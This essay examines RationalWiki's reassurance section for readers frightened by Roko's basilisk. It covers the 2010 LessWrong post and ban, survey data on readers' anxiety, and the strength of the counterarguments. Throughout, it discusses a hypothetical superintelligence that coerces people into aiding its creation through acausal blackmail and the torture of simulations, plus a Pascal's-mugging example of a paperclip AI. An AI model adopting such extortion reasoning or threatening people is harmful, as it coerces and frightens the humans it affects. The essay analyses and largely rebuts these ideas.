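# RationalWiki's reassurance section for readers afraid of Roko's basilisk

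## The basilisk, the LessWrong ban and the origin of RationalWiki's section

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from July 2010. It holds that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it. The threat applies only to people who know of it, so reading the argument seemed to put the reader at risk. This is why it is named after the basilisk, a legendary creature that kills anyone who sees it.

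A user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for five years. For much of that time, RationalWiki had the fullest public account of the idea. RationalWiki is a volunteer-written wiki, founded in 2007, that criticises and often mocks pseudoscience and fringe ideas.

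RationalWiki's article, *Roko's basilisk*, mostly keeps to that manner. The tone changes near the end, under the heading "So you're worrying about the Basilisk", where the editors speak directly to readers whom the idea has frightened. They give several reasons why it fails and suggest spending time with reasonable people or seeing a therapist. Such a section is odd for a site known for ridicule. The editors say they wrote it because frightened LessWrong readers had been emailing them for help. Critics of RationalWiki describe the article's history rather differently, and judging between the two accounts requires knowing what Roko argued and what happened to his post.

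### What Roko argued

Roko wrote for readers who already shared a good deal of theory. Many of them followed the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), LessWrong's parent organisation, which hoped to create a "Friendly" superintelligence before anybody created a dangerous one. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the AI's goal. Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity's values would be if they were made consistent and complete, and then act on them.

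They also knew Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Suppose two copies of one program play a single round of a game. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, it gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, each copy considers only what its own move causes. Defecting pays more whatever the other copy does, so both defect and get $1 each. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's alternative, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. The two copies run the same procedure and will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each, and they cooperate. The theory was unfinished, as RationalWiki's editors like to point out. Yudkowsky's 120-page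 paper on it put off the formal algorithm.

The players in this reasoning don't need to meet, or even be alive at the same time. For example, Alice might live now, while Bob is a program that will run only in the future. If Alice leaves Bob a large sum of money, his code will make him do things she would like. Alice can read the code in advance, so she may decide to pay. This is called acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but who each act on a prediction of the other.

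Bob's code might also make him do things Alice would hate if she leaves him nothing. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that is supposed to work only because the victim predicts it. If Bob followed causal decision theory, his threat would not be credible. By the time he runs, Alice has either left him something or not, so he would gain nothing by punishing her, and she could see from his code that he wouldn't. If he followed TDT, he might treat his decision and Alice's prediction of it as linked, like the moves of the two copies, and so might carry out the threat.

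Roko put a benevolent superintelligence in Bob's place and the Singularity Institute's supporters in Alice's. The argument then runs:

1. A superintelligence acting for humanity's good would want to have existed sooner. Some 150,000 people die every day, and each day without it costs lives it could have saved.
2. It cannot change the past, but people in the past can try to predict it. If they expect it to punish those who did too little, some of them will do more.
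3. So it may have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future) and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them.
4. People who never thought about the matter are safe, because a threat they could not foresee could not have moved them.
5. The AI need not find its victims alive. It could punish simulations of them, and Yudkowsky had argued that an exact copy of a person simply is that person.

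Roko granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Roko also offered worried donors a way out, which was to buy a lottery ticket and commit firmly to donating the winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the donor would win and donate the money.

Roko meant all this as an objection to CEV, though it is easy to mistake for an attempt to raise money by threats. He proposed in the comments replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", the people working to reduce existential risk. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates and no extra money, Roko agreed and sided with the mob.

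For years, RationalWiki's editors introduced the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, an argument for accepting certain beliefs about AI and perhaps paying for its development. Rob Bensinger corrected this on LessWrong in October 2015. He explained that Roko had claimed that if we build this kind of AI, it will torture people who gave too little. Someone can accept that claim and conclude that nobody should build the AI. Bensinger added that the sites that described the basilisk as a way to raise money never cited anyone who had used it that way.

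He was right about Roko's conclusion, though the post did give some support to the other reading. Roko remarked that a reader could "give even more" to escape punishment, then added that anyone who reasoned like this would make a tempting target. In March 2021, the article's introduction still described the basilisk as urging people to support AI development, while a later passage said Roko wanted to expose a possible flaw in CEV. The difference matters to a frightened reader because an objection to an AI design, unlike the fundraising version, doesn't require them to do anything under threat of punishment.

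### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied to Roko with insults and capital letters, telling readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. According to RationalWiki, he removed the post and the whole discussion beneath it within four hours. In a notice, he cited psychological harm to some readers and banned further mention of the topic. He later said he had never believed Roko's scenario but had worried that some variant of it might work. He thought people should not publish a possible information hazard, meaning information that can harm those who learn it or others. Roko deleted the account's other posts and comments and left the site.

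The deletion also removed arguments that could have reassured frightened readers. Commenters had rejected Roko's reasoning almost at once, and their objections disappeared with his post. RationalWiki's editors and LessWrong's defenders agree on this, though they disagree about much else in the affair. Moderators also removed later threads, many of them full of counterarguments. In the March 2021 text of *Roko's basilisk*, the editors call the loss of the original comments unfortunate and direct worried readers to a saved copy.

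Some discussion of the basilisk remained on LessWrong despite the ban. In *Open thread, February 15–28, 2013*, users argued at length over whether the ban had backfired. A moderator who had just removed a separate post on the subject let the exchange stand, but told people not to link to outside discussions without a clear warning. In the same thread, a user asked whether the site had any way of dealing with mental health problems that posts could set off, naming "the forbidden Roko post", and invited private messages because they did not know whom to turn to. They got a few kind public replies, but none of these discussed what was wrong with the argument, which is presumably what a person in that position most wants to hear.

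LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own explanation of the basilisk. RationalWiki had published one more than two and a half years earlier.

### Where the reassurance section came from

The March 2021 text of the reassurance section briefly describes its own origin. RationalWiki's article on LessWrong mentioned the basilisk when almost nobody else on the internet did. Distressed LessWrong readers, who could not raise the subject on their own forum, then began emailing "various RationalWiki editors" (the wording of a footnote) for help coping with it, and the editors created a separate article in response.

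David Gerard, a RationalWiki editor who was also a regular on LessWrong, gave a more personal version in a 2014 LessWrong comment. He wrote that he had been getting email from readers who were obsessed with the basilisk even though they knew it was silly, and that he started the article "because individual email doesn't scale". He said he had received no more since. Gerard clearly took that as a sign that the article had worked, but the idea may equally have become so widely known by 2014 that frightened people had other places to go.

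Both of these statements come well after the event. The February 2013 thread is better evidence because it dates from the weeks when the article first attracted many readers. In it, a RationalWiki editor, whom other participants take to be Gerard, explains that the topic got its own article because people upset by the basilisk felt they could not discuss it on LessWrong, "so they come to RW contributors". The reassurance section already existed under its present heading, and the editor described it as "a distillation of stuff that's helped people". So RationalWiki did not invent the story about the emails later to make an unkind article look charitable.

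The editor was not proud of the article. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross had linked to it on 23 February, before it was ready, and the editor had spent several days "desperately fixing it up". Two bloggers copied the introduction that week, and their copies show that someone was rewriting it for outsiders. In *Roko's basilisk* (2013), from 23 February, the punishment of those who fail to help the AI is "conventionally comprehensible" and the lack of any causal contact is "the notable bit". *Roko's Basilisk* (2013), from two days later, has "simple enough" and "the weird bit" instead.

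The reassurance section also changed. In 2013 the editor thought that the discussion of probability, then elsewhere in the article, arguably belonged with the reassurance, and wanted to tell readers that Yudkowsky did not think the basilisk feasible. By March 2021 the section contained both. Some of its advice may have come from LessWrong. One reply to the user who had asked for help said that few therapies work well for "philosophy-induced existential depression", but that therapists at university health services might see a lot of it. The March 2021 section gives nearly the same advice and uses the same phrase, but it is unclear which text was the source for the other.

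The emails are harder to check. Only the people who received them, or who say they did, have described them, and their accounts give no number, dates or quotations. It is also unclear how many editors were involved, since Gerard wrote in 2014 of his own inbox, while according to the article's footnote several people received messages. Another user in *Open thread, February 15–28, 2013*, who thought Stross's analysis of the basilisk was rubbish, reported that traumatised people had come to them too. The RationalWiki editor said people had also gone to Alexander Kruel, who wrote a guide to defeating the basilisk that the reassurance section cites. This indirect evidence, together with the public request for help, makes it quite believable that some readers wrote to RationalWiki, but it cannot show how many did.

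A critic in the thread accepted that the emails existed but argued that RationalWiki's editors had no business complaining when frightened readers got in touch, because for at least two years the site had been the only place where anybody could learn about the basilisk. Another participant replied that this was like blaming whoever shines a light on a pothole for the people who fall into it. The critic has a point about cause and effect, however, since some of the people who wrote in may well have first met the idea on RationalWiki. The origin account in the reassurance section does not rule this out, but it leaves the blame with LessWrong's silence and omits what RationalWiki's own publicity contributed.

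LessWrong's history of the affair, published when the ban ended, starts the story earlier and does not mention emails. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a jeering passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, about an idea so horrible that the site had to censor it for everyone's sanity. "Yes they really do believe that", the editor wrote. Over time the passage grew into a separate article, whose authors had trouble following Roko's reasoning. This account is more compatible with RationalWiki's than it first appears, since both begin with a mention in the article on LessWrong and end with a page devoted to the basilisk. LessWrong's version adds that the mention was mockery and that the editor told readers the forum's members believed in the threat. A nervous reader would have learned from it that clever people took the danger seriously, but not why most of them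 didn't.

The most hostile account is *Reliable Sources*, a long profile of Gerard's work on Wikipedia and RationalWiki by the pseudonymous essayist TracingWoodgrains, who admits to having strong opinions and not being disinterested. TracingWoodgrains writes that Gerard began editing the basilisk article in early 2013 and returned to it hundreds of times over the years, out of growing hostility to LessWrong and a determination to make the basilisk central to its reputation. The edits are public, and the starting date agrees with the evidence from February 2013, but TracingWoodgrains infers the motive from Gerard's comments over several years.

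That inference doesn't fit the dates well as an explanation of how the article began. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard talked civilly with Yudkowsky and other LessWrong users through much of 2013, and relations soured after a dispute at Wikipedia that August. The separate article and its reassurance section were both online by February. Gerard already had complaints about LessWrong by then, with the basilisk near the top of the list, so goodwill was probably not the only motive even at the start. But hostility explains the hundreds of later edits much better than it explains why anyone would write a page of advice for LessWrong's frightened readers. Messages from those readers may also have contributed to the hostility. In the February 2013 thread, the RationalWiki editor named another person who received such messages, a persistent critic of LessWrong called Dmytry, and said they were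 part of the reason Dmytry was so angry with the site.

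## How many readers were frightened, and how badly

RationalWiki's editors never said how many frightened readers emailed them, so any estimate has to rest on other evidence. People who retell the story often conflate three reactions. Some readers believed Roko's argument, some felt anxious about it, perhaps only for a minute, and some were badly distressed even though they thought it was false.

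The reassurance section is for readers who were distressed by an idea they thought was false. *Roko's basilisk* describes people who "spiraled into severe distress" while realising that the idea was silly, and one subheading reads "I know it's rubbish, but I'm still anxious". Some people may therefore have needed the section even if almost nobody believed in the basilisk. But even if many people had once felt briefly uneasy, that would not prove that many needed the section.

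### Reports about individuals

The earliest report is in Roko's post. To show that people could take such a threat seriously, Roko mentioned somebody at the Singularity Institute who was "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". The nightmares came before the post, so they cannot be evidence that reading it harmed anyone.

The person later gave their own account through another LessWrong user. They had been a visiting fellow at the institute in 2009–10, and had at times been anxious about TDT, acausal blackmail and the possibility of living in a simulation, though not about the basilisk in particular. They would not call any of this a nervous breakdown, and thought anyone watching them would have noticed little out of the ordinary. The anxieties faded and had not troubled them for about a decade. People may play down an old fear in hindsight, but the phrase "terrible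 nightmares" came from Roko.

Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would have justified removing it even if everything in it was false. He didn't say how many readers he meant or what the damage was. He acted so quickly that he can only have known about first reactions. According to RationalWiki, some commenters had complained that merely reading the post made the future AI more likely to punish them. Another LessWrong user later recalled people saying at the time that some members had reacted severely, and thought "horrified" would be a mild word for it. This recollection is evidence that such reports were circulating in 2010, but not that they were accurate.

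Roko was unhappy too. When he returned briefly to the site a few months after leaving, he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He felt they had given him the means to do himself great harm through a moment's carelessness, even after allowing for the small probability, which he put at around 1 in 500.

The best evidence of distress in an ordinary reader is still the February 2013 request for help in LessWrong's open thread. The same request appeared in a thread about ideas that harm people by staying in their minds. The person who started that thread wanted to set up a private group for anyone with such an idea. Someone replied that mental illness in general was far more common on LessWrong than trouble with the basilisk, and that a basilisk group would attract almost nobody or be banned.

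The thread's author thought that people with these fears would keep quiet to avoid passing them on. If so, the small number of public complaints is hard to interpret. The ban also gave frightened readers a reason to say nothing.

In that thread Gerard explained why a reader would need unusual bad luck to be upset. He based this on examples he had seen, and called his evidence anecdotal. The reader had to accept certain ideas from the Sequences, the long series of Yudkowsky essays on which LessWrong was built. They also had to believe that these ideas combined in a particular way, be clever enough to work out the implications for themselves, and be "obsessive in just the wrong way". Gerard was a persistent critic of LessWrong on this subject, so he had no obvious reason to make the problem sound rarer than it was.

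Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and prominent LessWrong user, likewise wrote, "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". Gwern found it funny that people had confident theories about who was affected when they didn't know anyone who was. LessWrong's own page on the subject, *Roko's basilisk*, objects that other sites described the basilisk as a serious concern among LessWrong users with no evidence except LessWrong's moderation. The page admits that the ban made better evidence difficult to collect.

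A few people did take it seriously. Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director at LessWrong's parent organisation, said in 2013 that it was foolish not to. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, founder of a fringe offshoot of the rationalist community, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written about coming to believe that continuing to try to save the world would lead to torture "by a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s". This almost reverses Roko's scenario, in which a benevolent AI punishes people who did too little, so refuting Roko's argument might not have helped LaSota.

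### How "nervous breakdowns" got into Wikipedia

Wikipedia's article on LessWrong once stated that LessWrong had banned the subject because Yudkowsky had said that "it caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns". A reader who found this bizarre asked about it in a Berkeley rationalist forum and then on LessWrong. People in the Berkeley forum said the claim was false, but nobody could offer a source that Wikipedia would accept to justify removing it.

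A former Wikipedia administrator replied on LessWrong that this reversed the burden of proof, because the claim needed a good source to be in the article at all. The administrator said that none of the three cited sources supported the claim, and thought it came from a 2012 New York Observer article, which reported a rumour that LessWrong had removed the discussion "after a reader had a nervous breakdown". The administrator suspected that the rumour was a garbled version of Roko's sentence about nightmares.

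Another user checked the citations and found one that came closer. Its author wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had already given several users nightmares and "had brought them to the point of breakdown". If the administrator was right about the origin, the story began with one person's nightmares and became more extreme as writers repeated it.

Some of LessWrong's defenders went too far in dismissing the claim. One called it almost entirely fabricated, arguing that only Roko's remark about a single person resembled it. But Yudkowsky's deletion notice also resembled it, and there he referred to "readers" in the plural. Wikipedia's editors were right that he had cited harm to some readers, but they had no good source for "nervous breakdowns", which suggests people who could no longer cope with daily life.

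By November 2026 the sentence was gone. The article's new wording was that Yudkowsky had been concerned the post could cause distress. This is slightly too weak, because he said it had already done so.

### The 2016 survey

The only figures come from the LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which volunteers ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016. About half of its 3,083 respondents answered most of the questions on the basilisk. The "diaspora" was the wider group of people who read blogs connected with LessWrong. Among those who answered the questions about blogs, 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and only 13% regularly read LessWrong. The respondents chose to take part, so they were not a random sample even of this group.

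Seventy-five people (5.1%) called the argument correct, while 1,055 (71.8%) said it was not. The other 339 (23.1%) accepted it but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons.

Even 5.1% is probably too high. Eight of the 75 had said they didn't know what the basilisk was. Most surveys also attract a few per cent of absurd answers, and the organiser regretted not adding a control question about whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus. Only about half of the 75 thought ideas like the basilisk were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is odd if they expected an AI to punish them. Among all respondents, more people thought such ideas were dangerous because they made everyone involved look foolish than for reasons of decision theory. Some believers may have hidden their opinion, but only eight people skipped the question about whether they had heard of the basilisk and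 then answered the first question after the basilisk section.

More people, 331 (20.6%), had felt some anxiety about the basilisk at some time, though 189 of them said this was only because they worried about everything. When they took the survey, 89 people (5.5%) were worried, and 60 of those gave the same explanation. The organiser suspected that the constant repetition of "basilisk" and "worry" in the questions had unsettled a few people.

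At most 75 of the 331 anxious people could have called the argument correct without reservation, so at least 256 had felt anxious about an argument they did not fully endorse. RationalWiki's editors were therefore describing a reaction that people really had, although most of these people were probably not in severe distress.

RationalWiki's article includes only the survey question about ever having felt anxiety. Its editors warn that the respondents were self-selected, but still conclude that the answers show "non-negligible ongoing concern" six years after the post. Anxiety felt at some point in those six years may have passed, so the answers can't show that the concern was ongoing. The editors should have used the question about current worry, which produced a figure about a quarter as large.

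Respondents also gave the longest time they had spent worrying about the basilisk. Of the 1,518 who answered, 714 had never worried. The other 804 divide as follows:

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share of the 804 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A few seconds | 237 | 29.5% |
| A minute | 298 | 37.1% |
| An hour | 176 | 21.9% |
| One to three days | 68 | 8.5% |
| A week | 12 | 1.5% |
| A month or more | 13 | 1.6% |

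Of the 804 people who had worried, 711 (88%) had never worried for more than an hour. The organiser's analysis gives this figure as 93.8%, but that is the share of everyone who answered, including the 714 who never worried at all. The share of worriers who worried for longer than an hour is therefore nearly 12%, rather than about 6%. The 13 people at the bottom of the table include four who chose "years".

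Although 804 people gave a length of time for their worry, only 331 said they had ever felt anxiety, so they must have read the two questions differently. Perhaps many of those who chose a few seconds or a minute did not count such a brief worry as anxiety. This affects how serious the problem looks, because the 93 people who had worried for a day or more are 12% of those who gave a length of time, but 28% of the anxious group if all of them also reported anxiety.

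Long-lasting worry was rare, but common enough that the emails to RationalWiki are plausible. The survey may have missed some of the worst cases, because people who had left the community over the basilisk, or who avoided any mention of it, were unlikely to fill in a questionnaire that typically took 40 minutes and had a whole section on the subject.

Respondents' reported donations are another clue to how frightened they were. People who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and so were people who believed the argument. The organiser thought that people capable of worrying about the basilisk were likely to worry about AI in general and to donate for that reason. This seems a better explanation than fear of the basilisk, because the most common donation among the worriers was $10, and Roko's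 AI would punish anyone who gave less than all their disposable income. The organiser warned that a single false answer about money could distort these figures.

RationalWiki was one of the main places where respondents had met the argument, named by 314 people (19.6%), almost as many as the 323 who named Roko's post. These 314 are the closest available count of the reassurance section's possible readers, though the section comes at the end of the article and some may have stopped before reaching it.

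### Mental health and clinical evidence

The organiser also compared anxiety about the basilisk with respondents' mental health, partly because a critic had called the basilisk a "referendum on autism". Autistic people were more likely than others to have felt anxious about it. The difference was much larger for people with anxiety disorders, and especially those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which fits Gerard's remark about obsessiveness. People with schizophrenia seemed less likely to have felt anxious, but the organiser thought this might be due to chance because the numbers were small.

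The finding about OCD probably rests on small numbers as well. In an earlier survey of LessWrong users (*2014 Survey Results*), 30 people (2.0%) reported a formal diagnosis of OCD and another 76 (5.1%) had diagnosed themselves. At the same rate, the roughly 1,600 people who answered the 2016 question about anxiety would include only about 32 with a formal diagnosis. That may be enough to suggest who was most at risk, but if a few of them had answered differently, the measured effect could have been much larger or smaller.

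No published clinical report appears to describe a patient frightened by the basilisk. Ishikawa (2024), in *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, describes one of the closest cases, a patient with severe OCD who was afraid of using the internet. When near computers, the patient had intrusive urges to send offensive messages such as death threats, and kept checking that connected devices were off. As with fear of the basilisk, the obsession involved a new technology, but this patient was afraid of harming other people, while a reader of Roko's post would be afraid of what an AI might do to them.

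No later survey appears to have repeated the 2016 questions. The basilisk has since reached a much larger audience through, among other things, a song by Grimes and the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. Most of that audience has presumably never read the Sequences. If Gerard was right about what it takes to be upset by the basilisk, they should be less likely to worry than the people who took the survey.

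## The arguments that the basilisk fails, and how well they hold

RationalWiki's editors wrote the reassurance section "more in-universe" than the rest of their article, meaning that they argue from within LessWrong's ideas instead of mocking them. Most people don't need arguments of this kind. According to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post for outsiders, the basilisk rests on at least four premises that are almost unique to LessWrong. Rejecting one of them is often enough to dismiss the basilisk. For example, a person who doesn't regard a simulated copy as themselves has little reason to fear its torture. The readers who wrote to RationalWiki had presumably accepted most of the premises, so the section's arguments have to work for someone who grants nearly all of them.

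The section has five main arguments. Its two best objections are that an opposite AI is just as conceivable, and that no human knows enough about a future superintelligence for it to blackmail them. Neither depends on LessWrong's special premises. The editors develop the first but give the second only one line and two footnotes, in a list of twelve conditions.

### Twelve conditions

For the basilisk to work, according to the editors, all of the following must hold:

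1. A human brain can usefully model a superintelligence.
2. The probability that this particular AI will ever exist is not negligible.
3. The AI could work out and simulate a very close copy of the reader.
4. It would have no better use for its resources than torturing that copy.
5. It would think the punishment worthwhile even though it already exists and the original reader would feel nothing.
6. The copy's torture should matter to the reader as much as their own.
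7. The copy would still count as the reader despite having experiences the reader never had.
8. The AI could not also make copies of the people it came too late to save.
9. TDT is so obviously true that any Friendly superintelligence would adopt it at once.
10. TDT is a good guide to normal decisions, although Yudkowsky built it for strange cases.
11. Acausal trade is a meaningful idea.
12. All this is worth thinking about even if it happens in a universe with no connection to ours.

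The editors conclude that a story with so many conditions must be improbable, but they don't estimate the probability of each one. If each of the twelve conditions has a probability of one half, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all of them hold is 1 in 4,096. At one tenth each, it is one in a trillion, and at nine tenths each, it is 28%. So we can conclude very little from the number of conditions without good reasons for the individual probabilities.

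The editors cite Yudkowsky's essays in support of this argument, but he has also warned against multiplying guesses in this way, calling it "a doomed methodology". A LessWrong page, *multiple stage fallacy*, illustrates the problem with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and put his overall chance at no more than 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures still implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 75%. People who reason like this tend to choose middling probabilities, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had succeeded.

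The editors' list has similar faults. Anyone who thinks a copy's pain is their own will probably also think the copy still counts as them, so those two conditions are hardly separate. Two others are unnecessary, because an AI could use TDT to make threats whether or not TDT is a good guide to everyday life, and Roko's AI would exist in our own future, not in a disconnected universe.

If the AI appeared within the reader's lifetime, it could punish the reader in person, and the four conditions about copying people would no longer apply. Counting the two conditions about whether punishment is worthwhile as one leaves five, and giving each a probability of one half makes the chance of punishment 1 in 32. This is far too high, because hardly anybody would give even odds that this particular AI will ever exist. But an anxious reader who did the calculation this way would feel worse than before.

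If the AI can recreate a dead reader well enough to punish them, it can perhaps also recreate many of the people who died waiting for it, and then the delay does much less harm than Roko supposed. The AI would still have some motive to punish, because it might have far more information about a LessWrong user than about a villager who died in 1950, and it would still have a reason to prevent human extinction.

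The editors end by claiming that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is. This goes beyond the rule they rely on, which is that adding a detail can't make a story more probable. For example, "a superintelligence will exist and punish people" can't be more probable than "a superintelligence will exist". The rule applies only to a story and a shorter version of itself, so it doesn't imply that convincing stories are generally less probable than unconvincing ones. A plumber who has found the cracked pipe is more convincing than one who is guessing, and also more likely to be right. The editors' claim would also give readers who found the reassurance section convincing a reason to doubt it.

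### Tiny probabilities and opposite AIs

The editors next argue that the basilisk is too improbable to think about. They say people find it hard to dismiss a danger they can picture vividly, so they treat a negligible probability as worth monitoring. This is a fair description of many anxious people, but Roko had already answered the argument in the original thread. When someone objected that even 10⁻⁹ was too high a probability for such an AI, Roko replied that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ lives. Even 1 in 10³⁰, the editors' example of a negligible probability in the list of conditions, gives 10²⁰ lives.

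Roko was counting the lives that a lower risk of extinction would save, whereas a frightened reader is thinking about their own torture. The same calculation favours giving in to any threat that grows faster than its probability shrinks. In the problem known as Pascal's mugging, someone threatens an astronomical harm unless the victim hands over something small, and the victim complies because the harm multiplied by its tiny probability still exceeds the loss. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale. A probability of 10⁻¹² might be enough to make the AI comply, and that is the combined probability of the twelve conditions at one tenth each.

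A person can reasonably refuse to base their decisions on such small probabilities. But the readers the editors had in mind had learned the opposite on LessWrong, where the slogan was "shut up and multiply", so just telling them the probability is small doesn't address their worry.

The many-gods objection does better. It began as a reply to Pascal's wager: a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest is just as conceivable as one who punishes unbelievers. Yudkowsky made the same point about AIs in the original thread, and in 2020, according to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko agreed that it defeats the basilisk too. Suppose AI A punishes people who don't help to create it and AI B punishes people who do help A. Call their probabilities *p* and *q*, let *L* be the harm that either would inflict, and let *c* be the cost of helping. Helping A avoids an expected harm of *pL* but adds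 one of *qL*, so it is worthwhile only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

If *p* and *q* are equal, the left side is zero however large *L* is, and a reader who helps has wasted *c*. The objection can therefore work against an enormous threat even though a small probability alone can't.

The argument works only if *p* and *q* are very nearly equal, since an enormous *L* would magnify any difference. Being able to imagine AI B doesn't make it as probable as AI A. The editors try to address this by pointing out how many different AIs are possible, but nobody will choose among them at random. Horosphere, a LessWrong user who has argued at length that the basilisk may work on humans, thinks AI A is more likely because it is simpler and far more people have thought of it.

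A critic answered that what people have thought of has almost no influence on which AI anyone eventually builds. The critic also argued that any AI that wants to exist, including AI B, has a reason to deter people from helping its rivals, because that help makes its own existence less likely. RationalWiki's article offers a different candidate, the computer AM in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which hates humanity for having created it. Horosphere replied that the rivals might agree to extort humanity as a group. But some of them would have directly opposed goals and others might care about human welfare, so it is hard to see why they would form an alliance.

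The objection is not a proof, because nobody can show that *p* equals *q*. But a frightened reader has no good way of telling which is larger, so they can't know whether helping would make them safer or less safe. Making the punishment worse doesn't change that.

### Ignoring the threat

The next argument is that an AI won't use a threat that doesn't work. If a reader will refuse to comply whatever punishment they foresee, punishing them uses resources and achieves nothing, so an AI that can predict the refusal has no reason to do it. If it can't predict the refusal, the editors add, its simulation of the reader is either too poor to guide its decisions or too different to count as the reader. They take the basic idea from Yudkowsky's angry reply to Roko. They cite Alexander Kruel's guide, *How to defeat Roko's basilisk and stop worrying*, as evidence that people have worked through the fear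 and calmed down.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed a successor to TDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent that follows this theory refuses to pay a blackmailer even after receiving the blackmail letter, and a blackmailer who foresees this doesn't send one. So under the kind of theory that made Roko's threat look credible, the victim should refuse. Someone who has never accepted such a theory may find this argument strange but doesn't need it, because the threat depends on the same premises. The argument is not a general proof, however. Yudkowsky admitted in 2010 that he didn't have one, and the 2017 paper deals with simplified cases in which the agents understand their situation correctly.

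Relying on refusal has two problems. First, an AI might threaten people in general, as courts imprison a thief partly to deter others, so a reader who refused to give in could still be punished to influence everyone else. Second, the argument seems to make safety depend on the reader's resolve, which frightened people tend to doubt. One frightened commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a list of questions and answers by LessWrong moderator Raemon, had been thinking about the subject for about ten months and worried most about having already thought about it in too much detail. Someone in that position may believe it is too late for them to "just ignore it".

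Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation, which Raemon quotes at length, handles both problems better. Causal decision theory rules out the threat, as it did for Bob. Under theories like TDT the threat could work, but only if the victim knows a great deal about the AI. Alice could read Bob's code, whereas nobody can read the code of a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

The AI would do best if people believed in the punishment and it never had to carry it out. This could fail only if people could tell a bluffing AI from a sincere one. They can't, so the AI gets whatever help their fear produces without punishing anybody. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth", himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

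The comparison with courts therefore fails, because people can see that thieves go to prison but can't see what a future AI does. The reader doesn't need unusual willpower either, since someone who has worried about the basilisk for ten months knows no more about its code than they did at the start. Even a donation made out of fear gives the AI no reason to punish anyone, because it would have had the money anyway.

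Yudkowsky added that there were other obstacles, which he would not describe in case somebody found a way around them. This fit his view of information hazards, but it is a poor way to reassure people who already suspect that experts are hiding something.

### The case that the basilisk works

In April 2026, Horosphere made the opposing case in a LessWrong post, which other users voted down to a score of −8. Horosphere mainly disputed the claim that humans know too little, arguing that people need to understand only the part of a superintelligence's reasoning that determines whether it punishes them, and that this part might be simple enough for a human to follow. Horosphere added that the AI might save resources by carrying out the punishment in only a small share of possible worlds. Horosphere thought the question was still open because LessWrong's users agree that the basilisk fails but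 disagree about why, and considered even a 0.1% probability too high to ignore.

Horosphere has also written that, because of the basilisk, they would not contribute to AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) even if they could. So the idea can influence what at least one person is willing to do. The argument from ignoring threats assumes that the idea has no such influence, which is another reason not to rely on that argument alone.

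The simplicity of the reasoning doesn't make the threat credible, though. A human can see that an AI would gain by punishing people, but can just as easily see that it would gain more by only letting them believe it will. Understanding both ideas doesn't tell the human which one a real AI would act on. Horosphere replies that if the AI could logically discard the plan to punish, the human must have been wrong to find it sound. That is true, but humans are often wrong about such things, and an AI has no reason to punish them just to make their predictions correct. The disagreement over why the basilisk fails is also weak support for the threat, since different people can notice different flaws in a bad argument.

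A commenter on Raemon's page asked why an AI wouldn't torture people if doing so made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. This is a better question, and nobody there answered it. By the time the AI could act, people would already have cooperated or not. Its choice could make a difference only to the extent that their predictions followed what it would really do. Yudkowsky's argument implies that this connection is very weak, though it doesn't show that it is zero. But someone who insists that any remaining chance must decide the matter, because the torture would be so terrible, is repeating the reasoning of Pascal's mugging, and the many-gods objection applies to that.

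The reassurance section leaves out the simplest reply to Roko's original version, which is that his AI was supposed to share humanity's values. Yudkowsky put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero, and said that if he had expected a design to do this, he would have built a different AI. This reply doesn't apply to Horosphere's version, in which the AI isn't benevolent and simply wants to exist.

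The editors also suggest acting as though the simulation were already running and ignoring any possible punishment, but this advice could start a new worry. The LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* raises the objection that ignoring blackmail doesn't help someone who really is in such a simulation. In the post's example, one person in 10,000 thinks about the basilisk in the world as it appears to be, while nearly everyone does in a universe that AIs have filled with simulated people pondering it. A person would then be 10,000 times more likely to be thinking about the basilisk in the second universe.

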